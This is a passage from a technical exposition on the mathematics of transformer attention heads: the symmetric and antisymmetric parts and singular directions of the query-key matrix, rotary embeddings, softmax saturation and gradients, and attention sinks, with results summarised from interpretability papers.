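$$W_{QK} = S + T, \qquad S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(W_{QK} + W_{QK}^T\big), \qquad T = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(W_{QK} - W_{QK}^T\big).$$

The symmetric part $S$ gives a pair of vectors the same score in both orders, $x^T S y = y^T S x$. The antisymmetric part $T$ changes the score's sign when the order is swapped, $x^T T y = -y^T T x$, so it gives every vector a score of 0 with itself.

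A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $e_k$, which we can take to have length 1. Its score is then

$$x^T S y = \sum_k \lambda_k\, (e_k \cdot x)(e_k \cdot y).$$

A positive eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ raises the score of two vectors whose components along $e_k$ have the same sign, and a negative one raises the score when the signs differ. If $e_k$ separates singular from plural words, for example, a positive $\lambda_k$ favours pairs that agree in number. The symmetric part can therefore favour similar or dissimilar pairs, but it gives a pair the same score whichever vector is the query.

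Suppose the first coordinate marks verbs and the second marks subjects, and a head should attend from verbs to subjects but not from subjects to verbs. The matrix that does this is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The symmetric part contributes ½ to the pair's score in either order. The antisymmetric part adds ½ when the verb is the query and subtracts ½ when the subject is the query, so the total score is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A purely one-way preference requires symmetric and antisymmetric parts of equal size.

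O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, measured the balance between $S$ and $T$ in all 9,512 heads of fourteen models from the GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and Mistral families. The sum of the squared entries of $W_{QK}$ equals the sum for $S$ plus the sum for $T$, so each part makes up a definite share of the total. For random weights, the expected share of $S$ is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2 d_\text{model}}$, barely over half. In each model, the share of $S$ was larger than that in between 76% and 99% of the heads, and some heads were almost entirely symmetric. Nobody has yet explained why heads in models that predict the next token tend towards symmetry.

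### Why half the eigenvalues are negative

O'Desky also found that the symmetric part $S$ had exactly $2 d_\text{head}$ nonzero eigenvalues in all 9,512 heads, half of them positive and half negative. A head in the smallest GPT-2 therefore has 64 positive eigenvalues, 64 negative and 640 equal to zero.

Training has nothing to do with it. O'Desky proved that the balance follows from the query-key construction itself, provided that the rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are all linearly independent of one another. Almost any choice of weights satisfies this if the head dimension is at most half the width of the residual stream. There is a short way to see the result. The antisymmetric part contributes nothing to a vector's score with itself, so $x^T S x = x^T W_{QK}\, x$, which is the dot product of $W_Q x$ and $W_K x$. The identity $a \cdot b = \frac{1}{4}\|a+b\|^2 - \frac{1}{4}\|a-b\|^2$ then gives

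$$x^T S x = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\big\|(W_Q + W_K)\,x\big\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}\,\big\|(W_Q - W_K)\,x\big\|^2.$$

With 64-dimensional queries and keys, the right-hand side has 64 squares with a plus sign and 64 with a minus sign. By Sylvester's law of inertia, whenever a symmetric form is written with independent squares, the number of squares with each sign equals the number of eigenvalues with that sign.

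The number of negative eigenvalues of $S$ therefore can't distinguish one head from another, since every head has the same number. This weakens an earlier analysis by Migliarini, who found 33 negative values among the 64 largest eigenvalues of one GPT-2 head and suggested that negative eigenvalues caused the head's "self-suppressing" behaviour.

The sizes of the eigenvalues do differ between heads. O'Desky sorted each head's positive and negative eigenvalues by size and compared the two lists. The positive eigenvalues were larger in 57.4% of heads, the negative ones were larger in 14.1%, and the two nearly matched in the remaining 28.5%. These proportions vary a lot by model. Heads with larger positive eigenvalues make up 79% of the heads in OPT-125M but only 19% in the smallest Pythia.

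The theorem may seem to conflict with a finding of Kamath and colleagues, who saw eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ that skew positive in some heads and negative in others. But $W_{QK}$ and $S$ are different matrices with different eigenvalues. Take a head of dimension 1 with $W = u v^T$, where $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0.8, 0.6)$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

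The only nonzero eigenvalue of $W$ is 0.8, while $S$ has the eigenvalues 0.9 and −0.1. Both sets sum to 0.8 because a matrix and its symmetric part have the same diagonal. $S$ has one eigenvalue of each sign, so the positive skew of $W$ shows only in their sizes. Similarly, all 64 nonzero eigenvalues of a GPT-2 head's $W_{QK}$ could be positive, and $S$ would still have 64 negative ones.

Because $S$ has a negative eigenvalue, some vectors have negative scores with themselves. For example, the vector (1, −3) has a dot product of 1 with $u$ and −1 with $v$, so its score with itself is −1. This can happen even when a head's $W_{QK}$ has no negative eigenvalue.

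### Query-key direction pairs

An eigenvector of $W_{QK}$ is a single direction for both queries and keys. That suits a head that matches like with like, but not one that attends from verbs to subjects. The matrix for that preference, given above, has only zero eigenvalues. Singular value decomposition uses separate directions for the two sides:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^T, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}} \sum_{k} \sigma_k\, (u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j).$$

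The query directions $u_k$ are perpendicular to each other, as are the key directions $v_k$, and there are at most $d_\text{head}$ pairs. Each term multiplies the amount of $u_k$ at the query position by the amount of $v_k$ at the key position. For the verb-subject matrix, a single pair with $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$ describes the head completely. $W_{QK}$ determines the pairs, except that $u_k$ and $v_k$ can change sign together and pairs with equal singular values are not unique. The rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, by contrast, depend on an arbitrary $R$.

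Trained heads have many singular values of similar size. O'Desky computed $(\sum \sigma_k^2)^2 / \sum \sigma_k^4$, which is 1 for a rank-one matrix and equals the head dimension if all singular values are the same. The median over the 9,512 heads, whose dimensions range from 64 to 128, was 48.5. So the weights alone are not enough to identify a few important pairs.

A single score may nevertheless depend on only a few of its 64 terms. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, tested this in the smallest GPT-2 on 256 Mary-and-John sentences, which the model must complete with the right name. They looked at cases where a head put more than half its attention on one token, excluding the first token because heads often use it as a sink. For each such pair of positions, they computed the terms of the score and discarded the largest set whose sum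 was zero or less. Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only two or three.

The count was similar on 256 unrelated snippets of text, and it fitted what was known about individual heads. A head that attends to the previous token used mainly one pair of directions. Another, which helps the model avoid repeating the wrong name, consistently used about six. A head that detects repeated tokens used a broad set of pairs, as expected if it has to compare whole tokens.

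The small counts are weaker evidence than they look, because the discarding rule tends to produce them. If the 64 terms were independent random numbers whose total was one standard deviation above zero, the rule would leave only four or five. The stronger evidence is that the same pairs recurred from sentence to sentence, and that changing them changed the model's answer. Franco and Crovella removed only the part of an earlier head's output that lay in the selected directions. This barely altered the residual vector (the cosine similarity before and after was generally above 0.999), but it weakened the model's preference for the right name in almost all cases. Doubling the same part strengthened the preference.

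*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) developed this into a method that uses one run of the model to trace which earlier components cause a head to attend where it does. The method worked on the scores and replaced softmax with a linear stand-in. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presented a version called ACC++ that uses the real softmax. ACC++ ranks all combinations of an earlier component and a singular direction by their effect on the attention weight, then removes them one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. It also matches components with directions more precisely than the earlier method, which chose the two separately.

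For the name task in Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, the average trace shrank from 688 components and 7,086 connections to 87 and 215. Most of the connections used only one singular direction. The reduction suggests that many components in the old traces did not matter to the attention weight. However, Franco and colleagues changed two things at once, so we cannot tell how much of the reduction came from softmax.

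They also had a language model describe each connection from the texts where it was strongest, and tested whether a judge model accepted the description more often for those texts than for random ones. By this fairly lenient test, 63% of the connections in GPT-2 Small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The share was lowest in the largest model, so it is unclear how useful singular directions will be in much larger ones.

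Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested whether singular vectors correspond to meaningful features. They trained a toy model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions while a head learned to attend whenever one particular feature was at the query position and another at the key position. The top pair of singular vectors aligned with those two features. In a larger version with 100 features and 20 such pairs, singular vectors aligned with all 20 pairs.

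They proved that for one pair of features $x_1$ and $y_1$, training leads to a rank-one form with

$$u_1 \propto (XX^T)^{-1} x_1, \qquad v_1 \propto (YY^T)^{-1} y_1,$$

where the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the features that can occur at the query and key positions. If the features spread evenly in all directions, $XX^T$ and $YY^T$ are multiples of the identity and the alignment is exact. With several pairs the features must also be nearly perpendicular, since singular vectors always are. In the toy model they became so during training. But the toy model has one head, whereas the 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 share a residual stream, and it isn't obvious that features can arrange themselves to suit all of them. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the query-key space into low-rank parts by a different route,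 contrasting covariances instead of taking the singular vectors as given.

### How many directions a head needs

Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, asked how many singular pairs one can delete before a model gets worse. They studied seven pretrained models for language and vision, and ranked each head's pairs by

$$I_k = \sigma_k \sqrt{\text{Var}(u_k \cdot x)\;\text{Var}(v_k \cdot x)},$$

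where the variances are taken across the tokens of sample inputs. They then kept the smallest set of pairs that made up a chosen share of the total. The variances matter because a direction along which all keys are equal adds the same amount to every score of a given query, and softmax cancels a shared amount. The formula also discards pairs with equal queries and varying keys, however, and softmax does not cancel those. They act as a fixed preference for certain tokens, whatever the query.

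Deleting more than half of the pairs in the last four of the twelve layers of RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, lowered the score on a question-answering test from 83.0 to 82.9 out of 100 (29 of 64 pairs remained on average). Applying the same threshold to the middle four layers lowered it to 52.2. On a second question-answering test, truncating those middle layers using the full ranking left a score of 59.8. Using singular values alone left a score of 20.7, even though that method kept about ten more pairs per head. The importance of a direction therefore depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

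Sanyal and colleagues present the ranking as a way to predict which layers tolerate truncation. Truncating the layers they flagged lowered question-answering scores by at most 1.75 points, while truncating other layers lowered them by up to 50. But it is not clear that the ranking alone selects the flagged layers. In ViT-B, an image classifier, the same threshold saved three times as much computation in the first three layers as in the three they flagged, and truncating the flagged layers still lowered accuracy by three points.

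### Biases and added position embeddings

The score is exactly $x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j / \sqrt{d_\text{head}}$ only in a head without biases. GPT-2 adds a bias to each query and key, so its scores have four terms:

$$\sqrt{d_\text{head}}\; s_{ij} = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j + b_Q^T W_K x_j + x_i^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T b_K.$$

The second and third terms are each linear in one position's vector, and the last is a constant. The last two terms are the same for every key, so softmax cancels them. Of these three terms, only $b_Q^T W_K x_j$ affects the attention weights, by adding an amount to each key's score that does not depend on the query.

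GPT-2's position embeddings enter in a similar way. With $p_i$ for the embedding of position $i$, a head in the first layer scores two positions by

$$(x_i + p_i)^T W_{QK} (x_j + p_j) = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j + x_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j + p_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j + p_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j,$$

where $x_i$ now stands for the token embedding alone. The last term depends only on the two positions, and a head can use it to attend to the previous token whatever the words are. Elhage and colleagues explained how this works when the position embeddings are sine waves. Moving every position by one step then amounts to a rotation, and $W_{QK}$ can include the rotation that matches a position with the one before it. The BLOOM models use a simpler scheme called ALiBi, which subtracts from each score a fixed multiple of the distance between the positions.

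If we append a 1 to every residual vector, the biases become an extra row and column of the matrix, and the score is bilinear again. Franco and Crovella did this for GPT-2, with a 769 × 769 matrix that still has rank at most 64.

### Rotary embeddings

Rotary position embeddings change the form itself. They group the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotate each pair through an angle proportional to the position. If $R$ is the rotation for one step, the score becomes

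$$s_{ij} = \frac{(R^i W_Q x_i)^T (R^j W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}} = \frac{x_i^T\, \big(W_Q^T R^{\,j-i}\, W_K\big)\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}}.$$

The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the positions, so the head has a different bilinear form for each distance. The Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models all use rotary embeddings, sometimes with variations. Arcee's Trinity models omit them from their full-attention layers, so each head there again uses one matrix for every distance.

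The forms can differ greatly. Take a two-dimensional head in which $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are both the identity and each step is a quarter turn. At distances 0, 1 and 2, its forms are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix gives higher scores to similar vectors, the second is antisymmetric, and the third gives higher scores to dissimilar vectors. O'Desky's theorem does not apply because the rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ coincide. Computing only $W_Q^T W_K$ would give just the first matrix, which applies when a position attends to itself.

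Real heads mix fast and slow rotations. In the original design, the fastest pair of coordinates turns by 1 radian per position and the slowest by little more than 1/10,000 of a radian, which adds up to less than one degree over a hundred positions. The matrix for distance 0 therefore describes the slow coordinates well but the fast ones poorly. O'Desky and Sanyal et al. both used it for their rotary models. In Llama-2-7B, deleting pairs from the flagged layers on this basis raised perplexity only from 5.47 to 5.58, while deleting them from other layers raised it to 8.11, so the approximation was still somewhat useful for that model.

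At every distance, the rotation acts inside the 64- or 128-dimensional head space, so it cannot raise the rank or make the head read new directions in the residual stream. O'Desky's theorem also still applies, since $R^{\,j-i} W_K$ is another key matrix. However, the rotation removes most of the freedom to change coordinates in the factors. A general change would keep $W_Q^T W_K$ the same but alter the forms at other distances, so two heads with the same $W_{QK}$ can behave differently. To keep a single matrix per head, ACC++ applies the rotations to the residual vectors instead of the weights.

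### Normalised queries and keys

Many recent models also normalise each query and key before the dot product, which keeps scores from growing too large during training. The Qwen models since Qwen3 do this, as do Gemma 3, OLMo 2, Trinity and the model in *OPEN-1B*. Leaving out the rotation, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^T\, W_Q^T\, \text{diag}(\gamma_Q)\,\text{diag}(\gamma_K)\, W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}\;\rho(W_Q x_i)\;\rho(W_K x_j)},$$

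where $\rho$ is the root mean square of a vector's entries and $\gamma_Q$ and $\gamma_K$ are trained weights. The numerator is a bilinear form with a fixed matrix, but the denominator depends on both inputs. Doubling a residual vector no longer changes its scores. If all the trained weights are 1, no score can exceed $\sqrt{d_\text{head}}$, which is about 11.3 for a head of dimension 128.

Dividing by the size of the query rescales all of that query's scores together, which makes the attention weights flatter or sharper without reordering the keys. Dividing by the size of each key can reorder them. In the small one-dimensional head, the keys 2, 1 and 3 would all become 1, so the third position would attend equally to all three. Researchers can record the sizes on a single run and treat them as constants, as they do with layer normalisation, but the resulting form is valid only for that text.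 The spectral studies in this section all used models without query-key normalisation, so their findings about singular values and eigenvalues may not carry over to models that have it.

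## What softmax does to the scores

A head scales what it moves by the attention weights, which depend on the scores in ways that $W_{QK}$ alone does not show. Most of the examples below start from the earlier scores (2, 1, 0), which softmax turns into weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

### Only differences between scores matter

Adding a constant $c$ to all of a query's scores multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^c$, so the weights stay the same. The scores (12, 11, 10) and (−3, −4, −5) both give the same weights as (2, 1, 0). Scores therefore cannot be compared across queries, because a score of 10 can give a weight of 0.090 for one query while a score of 2 gives 0.665 for another.

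Part of $W_{QK}$ has no effect for the same reason. Let $\bar{x}$ be the average residual vector over the positions a query can attend to. Then

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^T W_{QK}\, \bar{x}}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}} + \frac{x_i^T W_{QK}\, (x_j - \bar{x})}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}}.$$

The first term is the same for every key, so softmax cancels it. If the vectors in a text have a large component in common, a very large singular value of $W_{QK}$ along that component can have no effect on the attention weights. This can't be determined from the model's weights alone, because $\bar{x}$ depends on the text.

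Dividing one attention weight by another removes the softmax denominator and leaves

$$\log \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik} = \frac{x_i^T W_{QK}\,(x_j - x_k)}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}}.$$

This is bilinear in the query vector and the difference between two key vectors. With rotary embeddings, different bilinear forms score the two keys, so only the first equality holds. $W_{QK}$ therefore determines the ratio between two positions' attention weights, but each weight also depends on all the other keys.

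### Keys compete for a fixed total

Because the weights sum to 1, one key can gain only what others lose. If the scores change by small amounts $\delta s_j$, the weights change by

$$\delta A_j = A_j \Big( \delta s_j - \sum_m A_m\, \delta s_m \Big),$$

a formula that *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention* (2026) uses to study tokens arranged on a circle. A weight rises only if its score rises by more than the weighted average. Suppose some feature of the query adds 1 to the first key's score and 2 to the second's. The scores go from (2, 1, 0) to (3, 3, 0), and the first weight falls from 0.665 to 0.488 although its score went up.

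Researchers who split a score into terms for pairs of parts therefore have to compare each term across keys. A large positive term does not explain why a key receives attention if the competing keys have the same term or a larger one.

Competition also limits what a head can measure. Suppose a head has to count how often a token has appeared, and gives every copy the score $a$ and every other token the score $b$. With $c$ copies among $n$ tokens, the total weight on the copies is

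$$\frac{c\,e^a}{c\,e^a + (n - c)\,e^b}.$$

Doubling both $c$ and $n$ leaves this unchanged. Arola-Fernández, Khadraoui and Arenas (2026) point out in *Everything in its right place* that such a head can detect only what fraction of the text the copies take up.

### The derivative and what gradients miss

The same competition appears in the derivative of softmax,

$$\frac{\partial A_j}{\partial s_k} = A_j\,(\delta_{jk} - A_k),$$

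where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. A weight's derivative with respect to its own score is $A_j(1 - A_j)$. It peaks at ¼, when the weight is one half, and approaches zero as the weight approaches 0 or 1. A head with a weight close to 1 is saturated, and small changes in its scores hardly alter the pattern.

Large changes in a score still affect the weights. The table shows how the first weight changes when its score drops to 0, alongside the estimate from the derivative.

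| Scores | First weight | Derivative | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.665 | 0.223 | −0.445 | −0.453 |
| (10, 1, 0) | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | −0.002 | −0.788 |

The estimate is nearly right in the first row but too small by a factor of more than 400 in the second, even though the head attends to that key only because of the score of 10.

Attribution patching makes this error. It approximates activation patching, which replaces one internal value with its value on another text and reruns the model to see how the output changes. Activation patching needs one run per value, and a large model has billions of values. Attribution patching instead multiplies each value's change by its gradient, which estimates all the effects with two forward passes and one backward pass.

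Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared attribution patching's estimates with true effects in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model. In one test, the prompt asked for the country of Barcelona, and the replacement values came from a prompt about Beijing. Attribution patching ranked many keys and queries far too low, including many whose replacement changed an attention weight a lot.

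Their correction recomputes the softmax exactly and uses gradients only from there on. For a query at position $i$, the estimated effect on a loss $L$ is

$$\sum_k \big(A_{ik}^\text{patched} - A_{ik}\big)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ik}}.$$

This works much better because the head's output is exactly linear in the attention weights, so the next nonlinear step comes only after the head has written to the residual stream. Replacing a key is also cheap, since it changes only one score in each row. If that score changes by $\Delta$, the new weight is

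$$A_j' = \frac{A_j\, e^{\Delta}}{1 - A_j + A_j\, e^{\Delta}},$$

and the other weights shrink or grow by a common factor. Correcting all queries and keys costs less than two forward passes. In the Barcelona test, the correction removed most of the serious underestimates among attention components. The full method, AtP\*, also deals with direct and indirect effects that cancel each other. Kramár and colleagues tested it on only a few kinds of prompt, because measuring the true effects is expensive.

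Gradients also fail to predict large increases in very small weights. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only when its score has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.001, a rise of about 6.9 takes the weight to about one half, but the gradient at the starting point predicts an increase of only 0.007.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found that gradients can vanish even without saturation. Let $z$ be an output logit and $g_j = \partial z / \partial A_j$ the effect of raising one weight alone. The chain rule gives

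$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j} = A_j \sum_{k \neq j} A_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

If all the positions with sizeable weights supply similar information, the differences $g_j - g_k$ are close to zero and so is the gradient. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and the values are 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing either of the first two scores moves its weight to the other position, so the output stays at 1. The output changes only when both are suppressed. Recomputing the softmax for one key does not help, because the true effect of changing one score is also zero. The zero gradient is therefore an error only if one wants to know the effect of the group rather than of a single score.

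Edin and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of the group. In the backward pass, they recompute the softmax with all scores halved, which flattens the weights and brings in positions with different values, so the differences no longer vanish. They also hold the layer normalisation scale fixed and divide gradients by two wherever two factors that depend on the same input are multiplied. On a benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, the combined method averaged 2.13 (higher is better), compared with 1.56 for a method that averages gradients along a path between two inputs and 0.93 for plain attribution patching. On the benchmark's other measure, it did about as well as the path-averaging method.

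The softmax change probably accounts for the smallest part of this gain. When Edin and colleagues removed the three changes one at a time in a related task, removing the softmax change usually made the least difference and sometimes improved the result. However, they found the redundancy in every text they examined, with averages of 65 to 1,200 instances per text, depending on the model and dataset.

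### The small-score approximation

When all scores are close to zero, softmax is nearly linear. Replacing $e^{s}$ with $1 + s$ gives

$$A_j \approx \frac{1 + s_j}{n\,(1 + \bar{s})} \approx \frac{1 + s_j - \bar{s}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of keys and $\bar{s}$ the mean score. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025) proves that the error shrinks with the square of the scores' size. The approximation respects two exact properties of softmax, since its weights sum to 1 and adding a constant to every score changes nothing.

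For the scores (0.2, 0.1, 0), the true weights are 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301, and the approximation gives 0.367, 0.333 and 0.300. For (4, 2, 0), the true weights are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, but the approximation gives 1, 0.333 and −0.333. The approximation gives a negative weight whenever a score is more than 1 below the mean score.

Where the approximation holds, the whole head has a simple form. Substituting it into the output gives

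$$h_i \approx W_{OV}\,\bar{x} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}}\; W_{OV}\, C\, W_{QK}^T\, x_i,$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the attended vectors. The head moves the average of the text, plus a correction that is linear in the query's vector. Its two matrices then act as one product, with the text entering only through its mean and covariance.

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes a two-head softmax model that learned to fit a line to examples in its input. Under the approximation $e^s \approx 1 + s$, the trained model carries out a version of gradient descent. Replacing the exponential with other functions that have the same kind of first-order approximation and retraining led to the same patterns in the weights. So in that task, the model uses only the linear part of softmax.

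Language models often have much larger scores. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), one first-layer head's scores between a token and copies of itself range from −50 to 100 before division by $\sqrt{d_\text{head}}$. For a head of dimension 64, the range after division is about −6 to 12.

Adding more terms to the approximation doesn't make it accurate at this scale. *HLA* (2026) compares weights before normalisation at scores of 3 and −6. Softmax gives the lower score about 8,000 times less weight than the higher one. The second-order formula, $1 + s + s^2/2$, gives it about 1.5 times more because the square of a strongly negative score is large, so keys that softmax would suppress would receive the most attention.

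### Where real heads operate

Softmax is simple at both extremes. With nearly equal scores, the weights are nearly uniform and the linear formula above applies. With one score far above the rest, the head is saturated, and

$$h_i \approx W_{OV}\, x_{j^*},$$

where $j^*$ is the position with the highest score. Softmax then just selects the maximum, as O'Desky shows by taking the limit in which all scores grow in proportion. A saturated head applies its output-value map to a single vector, but $W_{QK}$ still decides which one, and the choice can jump if a competing score overtakes the leader. Between the extremes, neither simplification works.

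Researchers often measure how concentrated a head's attention is by its entropy, $-\sum_j A_{ij} \log A_{ij}$, which is 0 if one position has all the weight and $\log n$ if all $n$ positions have the same weight. According to *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026), some heads in long-context models always have entropy below a threshold such as 0.00001, so their top weight is above 0.999999 for every query, while the entropy of other heads varies with the query. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that each of three small models has exactly one head that attends to the previous token with extreme selectivity.

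Saturation depends on the text as well as the head. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), memorised passages produced 1.40 times as much saturation as other passages in Pythia-2.8B, and 1.76 times as much in GPT-2-XL. Saturation also depends on the rest of the network. *Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs* (2025) removed layer normalisation and nonlinear functions in the MLP layers. Some of the resulting models had an unusually large share of nearly uniform heads, while in others the entropy of the deeper layers fell almost to zero.

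Training may favour saturation. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, studied a simplified head with trainable values and scores but no queries or keys. They proved that, with a standard classification loss and uniform initial weights, continuous gradient descent moves all the weight onto one position in the limit, even though many solutions with spread-out weights would do equally well. A position whose value is slightly more useful gets a higher score, which makes its value train faster, which raises its score further. This effect grows only with the logarithm of training time, so a real model may stop well short of the limit.

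These studies use different models and thresholds, so their results cannot be combined to estimate how many heads in a large model are near each extreme. The clearest figures are for attention to the first token. In *Softpick*, Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025) trained a 340-million-parameter model with ordinary softmax. On average, 63% of its heads put more than 0.3 of their attention on the first token, and 34% put more than 0.6 there. Low entropy in such heads does not necessarily mean that they attend to an informative word.

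### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it always attends to something. If it has nothing useful to move, it needs a sink, which is a token that can take the weight while adding little to the output. BERT's separators work as sinks because their transformed vectors are short. In models that predict the next token, the sink is often the first token, which is convenient because every later position can attend to it.

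*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a softmax head to form an attention sink. In one such task, each text begins with a fixed start token and contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token, and it must output zero everywhere else. This task imitates the behavior of real heads, such as one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token.

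The theorem covers models with a single attention layer. As the worst-case error goes to zero, the weight on the start token must approach 1 at every position except the trigger. If the head gave noticeable weight to ordinary tokens at those positions, its output-value map would have to send them to nearly zero, but the head needs the same map to pass on those tokens at the trigger. For deeper models, Ran-Milo proved only that a sink must appear in at least one layer at some position. The models have no MLPs, and the result does not establish how many heads in a language model face such a task.

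A single layer can solve the task with no sink if it replaces softmax with ReLU, which does not force the weights to sum to 1. In Ran-Milo's experiments, ReLU models matched the accuracy of softmax models and gave the start token almost no attention.

The theorem of Varre and colleagues suggests a different origin for attention sinks, since training can concentrate attention on one token even if the task does not require it. Both explanations can be true, so a sink does not prove that the head needed one.

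A head with an attention sink can still contribute to the model's representations. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) examined sinks in vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of words. In DINOv2-G, they found two kinds of sink that look the same in a plot of attention weights. One kind had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting these values to zero hardly changed the model's final representations. The other kind, mostly in deeper layers, had values of normal length, and removing their contribution did change the representations. Heads with this second kind of sink broadcast information by adding nearly the same vector at many positions.

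Evidence from language models is mixed in a similar way. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing any one head with a strong first-token sink barely affected scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. But *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that in models that also process sound and images, heads with similar amounts of sink attention had opposite effects when removed. Removing heads one at a time also misses effects that other heads can compensate for.

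A sink changes how one should read the other scores. If a key competes only with a sink whose score is $s_0$, its weight is

$$A_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_j - s_0)}},$$

so $s_0$ acts as a threshold. The key gets more than half the attention only if its score exceeds $s_0$. A reader who looks only at content tokens would see which ones score highest, but not whether any of them scores high enough for the head to move it.

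### Variants without sinks

If the sum-to-one rule causes sinks, relaxing it should remove them. One proposal adds 1 to the softmax denominator, which has the same effect as an extra key with a score of 0 and a value of 0. Zuhri and colleagues instead designed a function called softpick:

$$\text{softpick}(s)_j = \frac{\text{ReLU}(e^{s_j} - 1)}{\sum_m |e^{s_m} - 1|}.$$

Negative scores get a weight of exactly 0 but still count in the denominator. The following table applies the three functions to two sets of scores that differ only by a constant.

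| Function | Weights for (2, 1, 0) | Weights for (−3, −4, −5) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Softmax with 1 added to the denominator | 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 | 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 |
| Softpick | 0.79, 0.21, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With the two alternatives, adding a constant to every score affects the attention weights, and a head can turn off if all its scores are low. The scores are also easier to interpret because 0 has a fixed meaning.

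Zuhri and colleagues trained two models of the same size on 52 billion tokens, one with softmax and one with softpick. In the softpick model, no head gave the first token more than 0.3 of its attention on average. The final training losses differed by only 0.004, and benchmark results were similar. The researchers also tried a version that set negative scores to zero in both the numerator and the denominator, so that the remaining weights summed to 1. That version still had attention sinks, which is good evidence that the fixed total causes them. In long texts, softpick's weights become too small.

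Other designs support the same explanation. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) relaxes the normalisation and reports higher entropy in most layers and less attention to the first token. Arola-Fernández and colleagues built a layer whose weights can sum to less than 1. In small networks, it learned to give no output when the query was for an item that was not in its input. It matched softmax's accuracy only in the widest heads they tested.

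According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a head with the output gates described earlier no longer needs extreme scores to produce a near-zero output. Qiu and colleagues also gated the value vectors. This removed the extremely large entries that often appear in the residual stream at sink positions, but the sinks remained, so sinks don't require those entries. In vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues found that gates removed the sinks with near-zero values but increased the number of sinks that broadcast information. A gate can replace a sink that suppresses the head's output, but it doesn't give the head another way to send the same vector to every position.

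### Is the organisation of attention invariant to softmax?

*Intrinsic and Extrinsic Organized Attention* (Fasina, Pohle and colleagues, 2025) proves a much narrower result than its stated conclusion that attention is invariant to softmax under certain assumptions. If that conclusion held for ordinary heads, one could read the scores and ignore most of the effects described in this section.

They first reorder the rows and columns of a head's matrix so that similar ones are next to each other, then approximate the result by a smooth matrix $\tilde{f}$. Their theorem splits the softmax of this smooth matrix into contributions from coarse to fine scales. Writing $\phi$ for softmax, it has the form

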